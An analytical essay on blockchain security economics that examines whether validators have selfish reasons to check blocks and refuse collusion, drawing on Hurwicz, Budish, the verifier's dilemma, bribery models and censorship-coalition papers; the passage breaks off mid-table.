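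The large owners best placed to lead a fork may have taken part in the attack. Exchanges can run validators or vote with their customers' tokens, as some did in the 2020 dispute that split the Steem blockchain and created Hive. If they are among the colluders, ordinary users have to organise without them.

### Hurwicz's guardians

In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, the economist Leonid Hurwicz (2007) considered the same regress in human institutions. The Roman poet Juvenal had asked who would guard the guards a husband sets over his wife. If every guard needs another guard, enforcement seems to require endless guards.

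Hurwicz first argues that an equilibrium does not enforce itself. A proof of equilibrium shows that no player gains by switching to another permitted move, but real players may also be able to make forbidden moves. He calls the game that includes both kinds of move the "true game". A proof that slashing keeps validators honest may fail in the true game if the forbidden moves include blocking the penalty.

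He then describes several ways in which the regress can stop. Some penalties need no guard, such as the tyre damage that devices in car parks inflict on drivers who leave by the wrong exit. Supporters of automatic penalties see slashing in much the same way, although validators can vote to switch slashing off. Hurwicz also believes in "intervenors", who are similar to the public-spirited punisher. Their ethics rule out corruption, and they have enough power or standing to discourage it in others. He thinks such people exist, though they may be rare.

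Selfish people can sometimes punish corrupt punishers too. If the police are corrupt and so are their supervisors, but the supervisors hold elected office, voters can throw them out. In another of his examples, members of an agency took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, who passed a share to theirs. Unelected senior judicial officials ended this with a sting operation that advanced their own careers. A developer or exchange that exposed an attack might likewise gain customers or a reputation.

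Users choosing a fork resemble Hurwicz's voters, who he says have the incentive and the power to intervene. That is true of voters as a group, but he doesn't explain why any one of them would bother to find out which officials are corrupt. He also assumes free elections, which normally have an official count and a result that binds the losers, while a fork has neither.

Hurwicz also suggests a circle of guards. Guard 1 watches the treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 also watches guard 3. The circle ends the regress with three people if being watched is enough to keep a guard honest, but it fails if all three agree to share the treasure. Hurwicz concludes only that some societies can enforce some rules, which is a weaker claim than saying a community will always rescue its ledger.

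### One court for many crimes

Budish compares a blockchain with a bank. A robber has to get past the bank's guards and also risks facing police reinforcements and prison. One police force can protect many banks as long as criminals don't attack them all at once, and a court can deter many crimes it never has to try. A blockchain without outside enforcement is like a bank that relies entirely on guards and needs enough of them at every moment to defeat the largest possible robbery.

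Let V be the value of honest transactions in a period and A the amount an attacker could steal. Traditional enforcement has a fixed cost F, for police and courts, and a small cost c for each dollar of transactions. In Budish's simplified model, the cost per dollar of honest business is

- F/V + c under the rule of law;
- A/V on a blockchain that relies only on the continuing cost of an attack.

As business grows, F/V shrinks, but A is likely to grow with V. In his main example, protecting Bitcoin against a $1 billion theft would cost about $2.6 trillion a year. The United States spends about $300 billion a year on police, prisons and courts for all crime.

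That comparison applies to a blockchain where attackers keep their equipment. Budish calculates that security would be roughly 2,500 times cheaper if they lost it. Slashing can impose a similar loss on validators, up to the two-thirds limit described earlier. Beyond that limit, Ethereum relies on its community, and Budish speculates that the law would also become involved if the sums were large.

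Like a court, a community that is ready to fork protects every transaction at once and may never have to act. But the court in Budish's model also avoids the free-rider problem. The victim of a cheat pays to bring a case, and the court returns the stolen assets and fines the cheat. Someone who has lost 10,000 dollars will spend 1,000 on a lawsuit to get it back. The organiser of a fork restores everyone's losses, so other victims can free-ride on that work. A fork is also too disruptive to use for every small theft, so it mainly deters attacks that outrage a large part of the community.

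Budish objects that a community response depends on trusting particular people, which a blockchain was supposed to make unnecessary. On Bitcoin, changing the mining algorithm would punish honest miners along with attackers and leave the ledger open to another attack. His remaining objection applies equally to proof of stake. If a bank such as Goldman Sachs claimed that attackers had stolen billions of dollars from it, the community might well side with the bank, but it would have no obligation to help a victim it dislikes.

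Courts have weaknesses too, since anonymous validators spread across many countries are hard to identify and sue. Budish accepts that legal punishment would work, but asks what a blockchain's own form of trust adds if it depends on legal enforcement.

### Users that cannot judge

Community judgement requires users who can assess a dispute. Buterin recognised in 2015 that some can't, and called them "very stupid users". His examples include smart fridges, programs on other blockchains and autonomous agents. They can't get new information and can only follow fixed instructions. An AI agent that can read the news is better placed to judge, but it might still choose badly.

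He proposes that such users follow the market. Suppose that after a dispute one copy of SchellingCoin records the temperature in San Francisco as 20°C and the other as 4 billion. People who know the real temperature will want to use the first copy, so its currency will be worth more. A machine with no information about the weather can compare the two prices and follow the copy with the higher one.

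An attacker could try to raise the price of the false copy's currency. Buterin replies that other traders would profit by selling it, so in the ideal case the price stays right as long as honest participants have more money than the attackers. Even a successful manipulator ends up with tokens that become nearly worthless when the attack ends. But the price may take time to correct, and an agent that makes an irreversible payment while it is wrong loses the money.

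The agent also needs a reliable price. When the split affects only a program such as SchellingCoin, the underlying ledger stays intact and could record trades in both currencies. When the ledger itself splits, the price has to come from an outside exchange, and Buterin concedes that a simple machine can't verify that the exchange is genuine. For mining, he suggests substituting computing power for the price. People who were online when the fork appeared refuse to mine on the attacker's late version, so the honest version eventually accumulates more work, which any machine can measure. Validators' votes are a poor substitute because a colluding majority can produce them at almost no cost.

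Following prices is itself a form of free riding, since the agents rely on traders who have done the checking. It works while enough traders know the truth and bet on it. If most of the trading came from agents that only copied the price, the price would reflect little independent judgement.

The approach also limits what a system can control. Buterin notes that users can split a system only if it doesn't control anything of value that belongs to the ledger underneath. If AI agents used an arbitration program to decide who receives a payment held on that ledger, splitting the program would produce two rulings on the same money, and the ledger could pay only one claimant.

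## Does anyone have reason to check?

Somebody has to notice that a ledger is corrupted before a community can abandon it, and somebody has to submit evidence before a protocol can confiscate a stake. An invalid block takes more work to detect than a double signature because a validator has to go through the transactions, checking for errors such as a payment from an empty account or the wrong result of a long computation. Supporters of automatic penalties expect paid validators to do this work, while those who think the puzzle moves up to the validators expect each of them to leave it to the others.

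Suppose a validator earns $10 for endorsing a block that the ledger accepts, and checking the block costs $1. If the ledger accepts an invalid block, every validator's stake loses $5,000 in value. The protocol may also fine a validator $1,000 for endorsing an invalid block. The table uses these invented figures to show what one validator earns.

| | Checks first | Endorses blindly, no fine | Endorses blindly, with fine |
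|---|---|---|---|
| Valid block, accepted | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Invalid block, others reject it | −1 | 0 | −1,000 |
| Invalid block, others accept it anyway | −5,001 | −4,990 | −5,990 |
| Invalid block, this vote decides | −1 | −4,990 | −5,990 |

Without a fine, a validator gains from checking only when its own vote decides the outcome, which is rare. The reward doesn't encourage checking, because a validator who skips the check earns it too.

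As long as the fine applies and the other validators reject invalid blocks, endorsing a block without checking it saves 1 dollar if the block is valid and loses 999 dollars if it is invalid. Checking therefore pays if more than one block in 1,000 is invalid. If only one in 10,000 is invalid, the expected fine is 10 cents and a selfish validator skips the check. Once most validators do this, a proposer can get a block accepted that steals from other users. Cheating then grows until checking pays again, and checking reduces cheating until it is no longer worthwhile to check. Researchers call this problem the verifier's dilemma.

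*Data-Driven Model-Based Analysis of the Ethereum Verifier's Dilemma* (2020) simulated the problem while Ethereum still relied on mining. The dilemma got worse when fewer transactions were invalid, and small miners had more reason than large ones to skip the checks. The paper suggests that blockchains may work better if their designers ensure that some transactions are invalid.

### Fines with nothing to punish

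Reynouard, Laraki and Gorelkina (2024) explain in *BAR Nash Equilibrium and Application to Blockchain Design* why fines alone aren't enough. Their model has three types of agent. Byzantine agents may do anything, including sabotage. Altruistic agents always follow the protocol, whether from public spirit or because they can't change the software. Rational agents do whatever earns them the most. One agent proposes a block, the others vote simultaneously, and the block joins the ledger if it gets enough endorsements. In a BAR Nash equilibrium, no rational agent can do better by changing its own behaviour, assuming the Byzantine agents do their worst.

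Without fines, checking is an equilibrium only if each rational agent's vote would determine whether an invalid block is approved. With 101 agents and a quorum of 51, this requires exactly 50 saboteurs. If there are 49, one careless vote isn't enough to approve an invalid block, so each rational agent prefers not to check. If there are 51, the saboteurs can approve invalid blocks by themselves. With a quorum of two-thirds, which many blockchains use, checking is never an equilibrium.

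Reynouard and colleagues trace this to a conflict between game theory and engineering. A selfish agent contributes to the common good only if its own action makes a difference, but engineers design distributed systems so that no single participant's action does. In the refusal condition from the first section, good engineering pushes a validator's pivotality d towards zero, which reduces the validator's private interest in the ledger's health.

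A fine can replace that private interest because it applies even when the other voters reject the block, but only if someone proposes an invalid block. Suppose that one agent is rational and all the others are altruists. The altruists propose only valid blocks. The rational agent does too, because the others would reject an invalid block and the agent would earn nothing. Nobody is ever fined, so however large the fine is, the rational agent earns 10 dollars a block by endorsing blindly and 9 by checking.

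In the example, fines keep validators checking only if more than about one agent in 1,000 is a saboteur who proposes invalid blocks. If there are no saboteurs, validators have no selfish reason to check.

### Errors on purpose

Reynouard and colleagues propose combining fines with deliberate errors. Each proposer makes a private random draw that occasionally allows it to propose an invalid block. It waits to see who endorses the block and then reveals the draw. The proposer collects the usual reward, and those who endorsed the block pay the fine. The draw could depend on the proposer's signature of data in the previous block, because others can verify that signature later but can't produce it themselves. The scheme also ensures that the deliberate error is reported even if no one else has checked, since the proposer reveals it.

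Let r be the reward, c the cost of checking and F the fine. Reynouard and colleagues show that checking beats blind endorsement, whatever the other agents do, if the chance of a planted error is greater than (r + c)/F. In the example this is 11/1,000, or about one block in 91. Their bound is higher than necessary. A blind endorser can earn the reward on an invalid block only when it also incurs the fine, so any error rate above c/(F − r), or 1/990 in the example, is enough. A larger fine would lower the required rate further.

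With both fines and planted errors, blind endorsement is no longer an equilibrium for any mix of agents. Checking is an equilibrium as long as the Byzantine agents are too few to prevent a quorum. This supports the automatic-penalty view, because selfish validators now check out of self-interest.

However, the validators might also settle on doing nothing. If the altruists can't reach a quorum and no rational agent votes, every block fails, and an agent that starts checking alone does the work for no reward. With 100 agents and a quorum of 67, this equilibrium exists whenever there are fewer than 66 altruists. Fining agents that don't vote would also hurt honest ones with a broken connection. Reynouard and colleagues suggest restarting the system with empty blocks, which take no work to check.

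Validators may also save on checking by having one member of a group check the block and tell the rest. A saboteur who gets that job can lead the whole group to endorse an invalid block. Reynouard and colleagues consider paying informers part of the fine, but in repeated play the group can exclude an informer from future savings, which may be worth more than the bounty.

They also consider whether validators could discipline one another without planted errors, by halting the ledger for several blocks after someone is careless. Saboteurs could then pose as careless validators and trigger a halt whenever they liked.

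### Who can keep the secret?

Economists have studied the same problem in firms. *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2012) proposes a contract that gives a monitor reason to do the job even when monitoring takes effort and nobody else sees what the monitor sees. The employer can test the monitor by secretly asking a worker to misbehave from time to time. For example, a shop owner might ask a cashier to leave 20 dollars out of the till on randomly chosen days, and pay the guard a bonus for reporting it. The guard can't tell which days those are without watching the cashier.

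The cashier is honest almost all the time, but not always, because the tests require some real misconduct. This is called virtual enforcement. Hurwicz's circle needed each guard to watch another, but the shop owner needs only one guard, because the owner already knows what that guard should have reported on the test days.

The scheme works only if the planted errors stay secret. A shop owner loses money to theft and so has a good reason to keep the secret. A blockchain has no owner, and Reynouard and colleagues give the job of planting errors to randomly chosen proposers, who may have friends among the voters. A proposer who warned a friend about a planted error would save that friend 1,000 dollars. Members of a group that always warned one another could skip checking each other's blocks.

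Because the draw is private, a proposer can't pass off every failed theft as a test. But a dishonest proposer who wins the draw could attempt a real theft and use the draw as an excuse if the others catch it. To prevent this, the rules would have to cancel any planted block that gets through. A proposer also earns the same reward for a planted error as for a valid block, so a selfish proposer has no particular reason to plant errors.

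Software can do some of this work. *VeriLLM* (2025) describes a system that checks the output of AI models running on strangers' computers. Test tasks and real tasks have the same format, so the computers can't save effort by working only on the tests. Each verifier must also commit to its own results before it learns which parts it will have to reveal. A verifier that skipped the computation has almost no chance of producing the right numbers. An ordinary vote for a block is easier to fake because it contains no such results.

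### When one checker is enough

Some systems, such as optimistic rollups, need only one diligent checker. An optimistic rollup processes transactions on a separate ledger and posts the results to Ethereum. Each result stands unless someone successfully challenges it within a fixed period. With hundreds of potential challengers, it seems likely that at least one would be checking.

Liu and Zeng (2025), in *Games in Public Announcement*, show why numbers may not help. In their model, the operator of the rollup puts down a deposit S and earns B for posting an honest result. If it posts a false one, it gains Z when nobody checks and loses S when somebody does. In equilibrium, the operator sometimes cheats and the validators sometimes check. The operator must expect to earn the same from cheating as from honesty, since otherwise it would always choose the better option. If A is the chance that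 nobody checks, then

A × Z − (1 − A) × S = B, which gives A = (B + S)/(Z + S).

The number of validators doesn't appear in this formula. If the deposit is $100,000, the honest reward is $1,000 and the possible theft is $1 million, the chance that nobody checks is 9.2% whether there is one validator or a hundred. Each validator checks less often when there are more of them.

The table applies Liu and Zeng's formulas to this example. It assumes that a check costs $10, that successful challengers share half the deposit, and that validators share a reward of $100 per block. Validators who miss a fraud that others catch lose $1,000 each.

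| Validators sharing the task | Chance that each one checks | Chance that nobody checks | Attacks per million blocks | Expected loss per block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 9.2% | 200 | $18 |
| 2 | 70% | 9.2% | 301 | $28 |
| 10 | 21% | 9.2% | 449 | $41 |
| 100 | 2.4% | 9.2% | 496 | $46 |

Losses rise because challengers split the bounty, so attacks must be more frequent before checking is worth the cost. With these figures there is also an equilibrium in which one validator out of a hundred does all the checking. The expected loss then falls back to about $18, so the ledger is safer with one validator checking than with all of them sharing the task. Liu and Zeng nevertheless recommend adding validators, which they write can reduce losses. That may be true with other figures, such as a much larger reward for validators, but it isn't true with these.

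Liu and Zeng's main remedy is a small refund to operators who get caught. Everyone can see how much an operator would steal with a false result, and validators check larger amounts more often, so in equilibrium the operator doesn't care how much it tries to take. They argue that the refund would lead it to attempt smaller thefts without changing how often it attacks.

Liu and Zeng give formulas for this effect but no numerical estimate. In the example with one validator, cutting the attempted theft by 80%, from $1 million to $200,000, would reduce the expected loss by only 27%, from $18.40 to $13.50 per block, because the validator would also check less. Their argument for the refund also leaves it unclear why an operator would keep attacking at the same rate under the new rule, since by their own formula an attacker would earn slightly less than an honest operator.

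The bounty may not reach an honest challenger. *(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols* (2025) points out that a dishonest operator can challenge itself through a second account and collect the payout. In the paper's example, the operator would recover $50,000 of its deposit, while a validator who had honestly checked the result would lose the $10 it spent on checking. Giving challengers a larger share of the deposit would strengthen their reason to check, but it would also let the operator recover more.

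*Looking for Attention* (Lee, 2025) proposes testing validators directly. A contract on Ethereum occasionally selects a validator, which must then submit two numbers that are easy to find if it has processed the rollup's transactions. A validator that fails to answer in time pays a penalty. Because the contract makes the selection, nobody has to plant an error or keep one secret. A validator has a financial reason to check if checking costs no more than the penalty multiplied by the chance of a test and divided by the number of validators.

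Lee estimates the cost of running a validator at $600 a month, or about 14 cents for each ten-minute period. With ten validators and a penalty of $498, the contract needs to run a test in only 0.28% of periods, so each validator faces one about every 75 days. With 1,000 validators and the same penalty, it would have to run one in about 28% of periods.

This is cheap, but an idle validator could still pass if a diligent validator or the operator gave it the answer. Lee also assumes that Ethereum itself is secure and resists censorship, so the rollup's validators have a reason to check only if Ethereum's validators do their job.

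### Counting the checkers

A more direct solution is to make checking take so little work that nobody gains much by skipping it. *Adversarial procurement in blockchains* (2026) describes a plan in which Ethereum's validators leave the computation to specialised "provers" and check only a short mathematical proof of the result. A prover can't produce a valid proof of a false result, but if the ledger depends on a single prover, that prover can halt it by switching off its machines. Users would then need somebody to keep spare provers running, which is another shared benefit that each might leave others to provide.

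Outsiders can't easily tell how many validators check today. Lee notes that when no fraud occurs, a rollup validator who checks everything looks much the same as one who only stays online. *Defining DLT Immutability* (2025) includes an interview with one operator about checking software updates rather than blocks. The operator doesn't review new code and considers it enough if 5% or 10% of validators do. The operator believes that some validators review the code for ledgers with a lot of money at stake, but adds that "we never confirm it".

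A live ledger could supply the missing measurement by inserting harmless invalid blocks at random and publishing the share of validators who endorse them. Varying the error rate would also reveal something about validators' motives. If checking a block costs 1 dollar and the fine for endorsing an invalid one is 1,000 dollars, selfish validators should check when one block in 500 is invalid and stop when one in 100,000 is. If most of them still caught the errors at the lower rate, they would be checking because of habit, standard software or public spirit rather than the fines.

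## Does a single validator gain by refusing to collude?

A validator that checks every block may still join an attack if joining pays. Defenders of proof of stake argue that joining seldom pays, because validators own part of the system they would damage. The refusal condition represents this interest as d × h, where d is the validator's share of the damage and h is the validator's effect on the attack's chance of success. Validators together bear much of the damage, but each decides alone whether to join.

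### Many owners with small shares

Stephen Newman examines this problem among Bitcoin miners in *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks*. Let R be the reward for one block, T the number of blocks an attack lasts, and v the number of future block rewards that the miners together would lose if the currency collapsed. Budish had estimated that a briber could win over every miner by compensating them all in full, at a cost of

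(T + v) × R.

If v is 200,000, a little under four years of blocks, this comes to more than 1.2 million bitcoins, about 5% of the bitcoins in existence.

Newman accepts this as an upper limit but thinks an attacker can pay far less. As in the refusal condition, the briber has to cover only the extra risk that each miner creates by joining. If f is the chance that one miner's choice decides the outcome (the earlier d), the cost falls to

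(T + f × v) × R.

Newman suggests that f, the chance that one miner decides the outcome, is roughly equal to that miner's share of the mining power. If the number of miners who join is about equally likely to be anything from none to all, one miner among 100 has about a 1% chance of deciding the outcome. The table applies this estimate to miners with equal shares, with a reward of 6.25 bitcoins per block and v set to 200,000. It leaves out the rewards that miners give up during the attack.

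| Number of miners | Damage to each (bitcoins) | Chance of deciding the outcome | Total bribe (bitcoins) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250,000 | 100% | 1,250,000 |
| 10 | 125,000 | 10% | 125,000 |
| 100 | 12,500 | 1% | 12,500 |
| 1,000 | 1,250 | 0.1% | 1,250 |

The total damage is 1.25 million bitcoins in every row. With 1,000 miners, each bears a thousandth of the damage and has a thousandth of the influence over the outcome, so a payment of a millionth of the damage, or 1.25 bitcoins, is enough to recruit one miner.

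Newman calls this estimate of f somewhat arbitrary and builds a second model that doesn't need it. The attackers start some blocks behind and must catch up within a fixed number of blocks. At each step, a randomly chosen miner adds a block to either the honest version or the attacking one. If the miner adds it to the attacking version, the briber replaces the lost reward and adds a bonus. The bonus equals what the largest miner the briber wants to recruit would lose because of that one block, so it more than compensates smaller miners. It is high while the race is close and almost zero when the result is nearly certain.

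Under this rule, joining is the only equilibrium for miners below the chosen size. This result is stronger than Chung and Liu-Zhang's, because universal honesty was also an equilibrium in their game.

In Newman's main example, 60% of the mining power belongs to miners who respond to bribes and hold no more than 5% each, while the other 40% stays honest. Undoing 150 blocks, or about a day of transactions, would cost about 12,200 bitcoins on average (310 million dollars at 2023 prices), and the attack would have less than a one in a trillion chance of failing. Budish's formula gives a cost of about 1 million bitcoins for the same attack, some 80 times as much.

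The bonuses could reach 60 billion dollars in the worst case, so a contract that guaranteed every payment would have to hold nearly 200 times the expected cost. Newman suggests that an attacker might insure against the worst case, but it is hard to imagine who would sell the policy. The race would also take place in public and last about five days on average. Newman doubts that a community fork would come soon enough to stop the attackers from taking their profits, though he accepts that fear of prosecution may deter most people.

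He is more sceptical about public spirit. When F2Pool, a group of miners who combine their work, manipulated the timestamps on its blocks for a small gain, its members did not leave in large numbers. Staying in such a pool is a much milder offence than helping to rewrite a day of payments, but the members' decision to stay suggests that small participants rarely give up income to protect the ledger.

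### From mining machines to deposits

Newman considers Ethereum relatively immune because of slashing, and a preprint of *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* restricts its main conclusion to blockchains that rely on mining. A validator that signs two conflicting blocks can lose its stake even if its signature made no difference. Spreading ownership doesn't weaken this deterrent, since 1,000 stakes of $500,000 total the same as ten stakes of $50 million.

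In Newman's payoffs for Ethereum, a validator that refuses to collude keeps its future income only if the attack fails. Slashing therefore does little to deter collusion if validators expect a ruinous attack to succeed, as Karakostas and colleagues also found.

The block-by-block race is a poor model for bribing validators. A briber of miners can adjust the bonus as the race develops, but validators vote within a short period and need a fixed quorum, so the briber must set a price before seeing how the others behave. The simpler argument about small shares still applies wherever an attack leaves no punishable evidence. Censorship requires no double signature, so only d × h deters a selfish validator, and that product is smaller for smaller validators, just as it is for smaller miners.

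### When refusing means exclusion

If nobody offers a bribe, even a small private gain from refusing gives a validator a reason to refuse. But *Rational Censorship Attack* (Yeo and Zhang, 2025) describes a coalition that gives validators a reason to join without paying them.

Someone posts a smart contract that invites validators to join. The contract admits volunteers in random order until the members have enough voting power to run the ledger and few enough validators remain outside to escape notice. The members then ignore every message from outsiders and divide all the block rewards among themselves.

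Suppose 100 equal validators each earn 1% of the rewards, and the coalition closes at 80 members. Each member then earns 1.25%, and outsiders earn nothing. The validator that posted the contract has a guaranteed place, while the other 99 compete for 79 places. If they all volunteer, each expects 79/99 of 1.25%, or 0.9975%. This is slightly less than each earned before, but a validator that refuses while the others volunteer earns nothing. Yeo and Zhang call this a "tragedy of the commons" and prove that both posting the contract and joining it form an equilibrium.

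All validators refusing is also an equilibrium in this example, because a single volunteer can't form a coalition. This equilibrium is fragile, though, because in the model a validator loses nothing by volunteering for a coalition that never forms.

The threat of exclusion can outweigh a small owner's interest in the ledger. In the earlier example of 1,000 validators, that interest was worth 10,000 dollars. If a validator earns 20,000 dollars a year, a single year's exclusion would cost it twice that.

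The usual reply is that users would notice and the currency's price would fall. Yeo and Zhang assume that this happens only when the coalition excludes more than a certain number of validators, and that the loss would then exceed any gain. A coalition can stay below that number, which its members might estimate from ordinary network delays and normal variation in the number of active validators. But staying below it reduces the profit, because excluding validators with 1% of the voting power raises everyone else's rewards by only about 1%.

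Penalties don't help much, because the coalition decides what enters the ledger, as a coalition above Chung and Liu-Zhang's monopoly threshold would. The coalition could even restart the ledger from just before the block that contains the contract.

Yeo and Zhang think the most likely reason nobody has observed such an attack is that small exclusions are hard to detect, but the lack of observations is equally consistent with there being no attacks. They also suggest that some participants may lie about their voting power, which would destroy the trust the coalition needs. This risk matters more for miners than for validators, whose stakes are public.

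### Punishment can support any rule

Boyd and Richerson described a more general form of this trap in 1992. In their model, a group can sustain cooperation when members follow a rule, punish anyone who breaks it, and punish anyone who fails to punish. Failing to punish counts as breaking the rule, so the same penalty applies at every level of the regress. However, this kind of punishment can sustain a bad rule as well as a good one.

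Suppose a rule requires each of ten members to burn 5 units of money every round. If a member doesn't burn the money or doesn't join in the fining, the other nine each fine it 3 units. A member that stops burning money saves 5 units and loses 27. The calculation would be the same if the 5 units went into a public pot, because it doesn't include the benefit to the group. The model explains how a rule can last once it is common, but not which rule a group will adopt.

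Yeo and Zhang's coalition works similarly, since a validator joins to avoid the penalty for staying outside, whether or not the coalition benefits anyone. It is also easier to sustain, because the coalition shares its gains only among validators who take part in the exclusion.

People enforce harmful rules in the laboratory. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* (Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues, 2017) changed the public goods game so that every contribution made the group poorer. Players still contributed more when they could punish one another. In a second experiment, most subjects thought it socially inappropriate not to contribute, whether or not punishment was possible. People seem to have enforced what they thought was proper, so validators who consider collusion disgraceful might also use punishment to keep one another honest.

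There is no general reason to expect the better outcome. In the model of *Interaction between games give rise to the evolution of moral norms*, harmful norms are as likely to evolve as useful ones, because whether a norm evolves depends on its cost to the individual and not on its benefit to the group. But separate groups may settle on different rules. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2010), in *Rapid cultural adaptation can facilitate the evolution of large-scale cooperation*, argue that fast cultural change produces these differences when several equilibria are stable. If blockchains vary in this way, users could move to the honest ones, provided they can identify them.

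### Whales and minnows

Yeo later helped to find a weakness in the exclusion attack. *A contribution to the critique of blockchain censorship* (Jiang, Yeo and Wen, 2026) divides validators into a few "whales" with large stakes and many "minnows" with small ones. To avoid detection, the coalition must include at least k validators, and a whale counts as only one, however large its stake.

In a hypothetical example, one large validator holds 30% of the stake and 70 small ones hold 1% each. All of them volunteer for the coalition, and the contract admits them in random order until its members hold at least half the stake. The table shows the share of rewards they can expect with and without a minimum number of members.

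| | No coalition | Half the stake is enough | At least 60 members as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whale | 30% | 37% | 28.5% |
| All the minnows together | 70% | 63% | 71.5% |

Without a minimum size, the coalition is often small and the whale takes a large part of the coalition's rewards. With a minimum of 60, the whale has an 85% chance of joining the coalition. If it joins, its share rises only from 30% to about 34%, because so few others are left outside. If it doesn't, it loses everything and the minnows divide the whale's rewards.

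Jiang and colleagues prove that, if the number and size of whales are fixed, such losses occur for some range of k once there are enough validators. They also simulate the attack with stakes from Ethereum and Solana, another large proof-of-stake blockchain, again requiring half the stake. For Ethereum, they group validators by owner because a large owner runs many of them.

| | Ethereum | Solana |
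|---|---|---|
| Validators in the simulation | 10,040 | 1,397 |
| Largest staker | 22.3% | 3.23% |
| Ten largest stakers together | 55.3% | 22.5% |
| Whales lose once the coalition must include more than about | 5,781 validators (58%) | 425 validators (30%) |

The theorem is much more conservative than the simulation. It guarantees a loss on Ethereum only with at least 7,232 validators, and it doesn't apply to Solana, which would need at least 224,137. If the coalition must include everyone, nobody is excluded, so the whales earn the same as they would by being honest.

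The loss can be small. The parameters that Jiang and colleagues use for Ethereum imply that two whales, the staking service Lido and the exchange Binance, together hold 30.6% of the stake. If each held half of that and the coalition had to include 80% of validators, their joint expected share would fall to 29.7%, a loss of about 3% of their income. This calculation covers only rewards, and a fall in the currency's price would cost them far more.

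Jiang and colleagues conclude that the whales would stay out and that the minnows would then struggle to launch the attack. This doesn't quite follow, because they compare the whales' income in an attack with their income when there is no attack. In the example with one whale, the minnows own 70% of the stake and can form the coalition without the whale. The whale expects 28.5% if it joins and nothing if it refuses, so it joins even though it would prefer no attack.

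On Ethereum, the minnows hold 69.4% of the stake, more than the half that the simulation requires. If the coalition needed two-thirds, the two whales could realistically block it, but only by refusing together. The coalition would then have to recruit almost all the minnows.

The result also depends on random admission. Jiang and colleagues leave open what happens if whales use bribes or influence to secure the first places. In the 80% case, two whales with guaranteed places would expect 35.5% of the rewards instead of 30.6%, which would give them good reason to organize the attack themselves.

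### Spreading the stake or concentrating it

Large owners have much more reason than small ones to resist an attack that damages everyone. If an attack does 1 billion dollars of damage, an owner with 22.3% of the stake bears 223 million dollars of it. If its participation would raise the chance of success by 50 percentage points, it should refuse any bribe below about 111 million dollars, even without slashing. The small validator in the earlier example would accept anything over 10,000 dollars. Newman gives a case in which two miners with 15% each can defeat an attack by acting as one, because together they are too large for the bribe to be worth taking.

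However, the same concentration makes a conspiracy easier to arrange. Ethereum's three largest stakers together hold 35.8% of the stake, enough to stop blocks from becoming final. They could negotiate in private without posting a contract. The losses they would suffer would deter them from wrecking the currency, but would do much less to deter them from quietly excluding small rivals.

The protection also depends on who owns the stake. Exchanges stake largely on behalf of customers, so they, like delegates, may bear little of the damage. Newman calculates that a manager who receives 1% of a mining pool's profits is as easy to bribe as a miner one-hundredth the size of the pool, even though the manager has the influence of the whole pool. Concentration therefore helps most when the people who control the votes also own the stake, and when the attack would do visible harm.

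### Free riders inside the cartel

Cartels need cooperation too, and how hard it is to get depends on what the members have to do. Excluding outsiders is the easiest case because every member profits from it. If a coalition of 80 equal validators expels one of its members, each remaining member's share rises from 1.25% to 1.27%, so nobody loses anything by punishing.

The coalition's weakness is mistrust among its members. Each would earn more in a smaller coalition, so each has to wonder whether it will be expelled next. In the model, only the fear of detection prevents further expulsions. Validators may also compete to post the contract, because whoever posts it is guaranteed a place. Yeo and Zhang show that if several contracts appear at once, volunteers may split among them so that none gets the votes it needs. They regard this as a possible defence, though it fails if everyone expects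 the others to join the first contract that appears.

Censoring transactions is harder, because members have to turn down money. Suppose a cartel wants to keep out a transaction with a $5,000 fee. Any member whose turn it is to propose a block can include the transaction and collect the whole fee, while the harm to the cartel is spread across all its members. To prevent this, the other members must refuse to vote for that block. Refusing may cost them rewards, so each would prefer that someone else do it. This is the second-order free-rider problem again, with the cartel as the group that needs punishers.

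The cartel has some advantages in getting its members to punish defectors. Validators sign their votes, so the members can see who broke ranks. In *The evolution of altruistic punishment*, Boyd and colleagues found that punishers' disadvantage shrinks as defectors become rare. A cartel with good discipline can therefore maintain it at little expense, just as an honest group can. Users can try to break that discipline by offering higher fees, but they face the same free-rider problem as victims funding a counter-bribe.

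All members of the cartel also rely on its secrecy, and any of them could profit by breaking it. Yeo and Zhang note that validators may profit from attacking their own blockchain by short selling its currency, or betting that the price will fall. A member could make the same bet and then expose the cartel. Unlike a slashing bounty, this reward doesn't require the cartel's votes. The informer would need convincing proof and a bet large enough to cover the fall in the value of its own stake, so the option suits small members better than large ones.

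### Measuring the motive to resist

Public stake data show how many votes a validator has but not how much it would lose in an attack. To estimate that loss, researchers would need to know who owns the stake behind the large operators and how the operators earn their fees. They would also need to measure how far prices fall, and for how long, after users discover collusion.

Voting records could reveal that proposers are quietly excluding some validators' votes. Network delays should affect a validator's votes in much the same way whoever proposes the next block. If one group of proposers repeatedly omits votes from the same well-connected outsiders while other proposers include them, delay is unlikely to be the reason.

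To test why validators refuse to collude, researchers could run a small blockchain with real deposits, offer bribes for an attack that slashing can't punish, and vary the number of validators while keeping the total damage the same. If Newman's argument is right, the bribe validators accept per dollar of stake should fall to about a tenth when there are ten times as many of them. If it hardly changes, their share of the damage isn't what keeps them honest. A second version could offer exclusion contracts instead of bribes and compare whales that can block the coalition with whales that can't. Both groups should refuse if Jiang and colleagues are right about what deters whales, but only those with blocking power should refuse if fear of exclusion matters more.

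## Do harsher penalties help when enforcers can be bribed?

If small validators gain little by refusing to collude, a designer might raise the penalty. In the 2010 model of punishment funds, harsher fines never do harm, because nobody can pay to escape them. Abdallah, Sayed and colleagues added bribery to that model in *Corruption drives the emergence of civil society* (2014) and found that harsher fines could cut cooperation roughly in half.

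### Buying immunity

The model has the same groups of five, population of 100 and five original strategies as the 2010 model, but players now also get back a share of their own contributions. Pool-punishers pay their fee of 0.7 to a central authority. For each pool-punisher in the group, the authority fines every player who hasn't paid the fee an amount B, even if that player contributed to the pot.

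The new strategy is the corruptor, who contributes nothing and pays the authority a bribe of 0.35, half the fee. The bribe cancels all the authority's fines, however large. It doesn't stop peer-punishers, who each take 0.7 from a corruptor, as they do from a defector.

The table gives the earnings, calculated from these rules, of one player with four partners of the same type.

| Strategy | Four pool-punishers, B = 0.7 | Four pool-punishers, B = 50 | Four peer-punishers |
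|---|---|---|---|
| Pool-punisher | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
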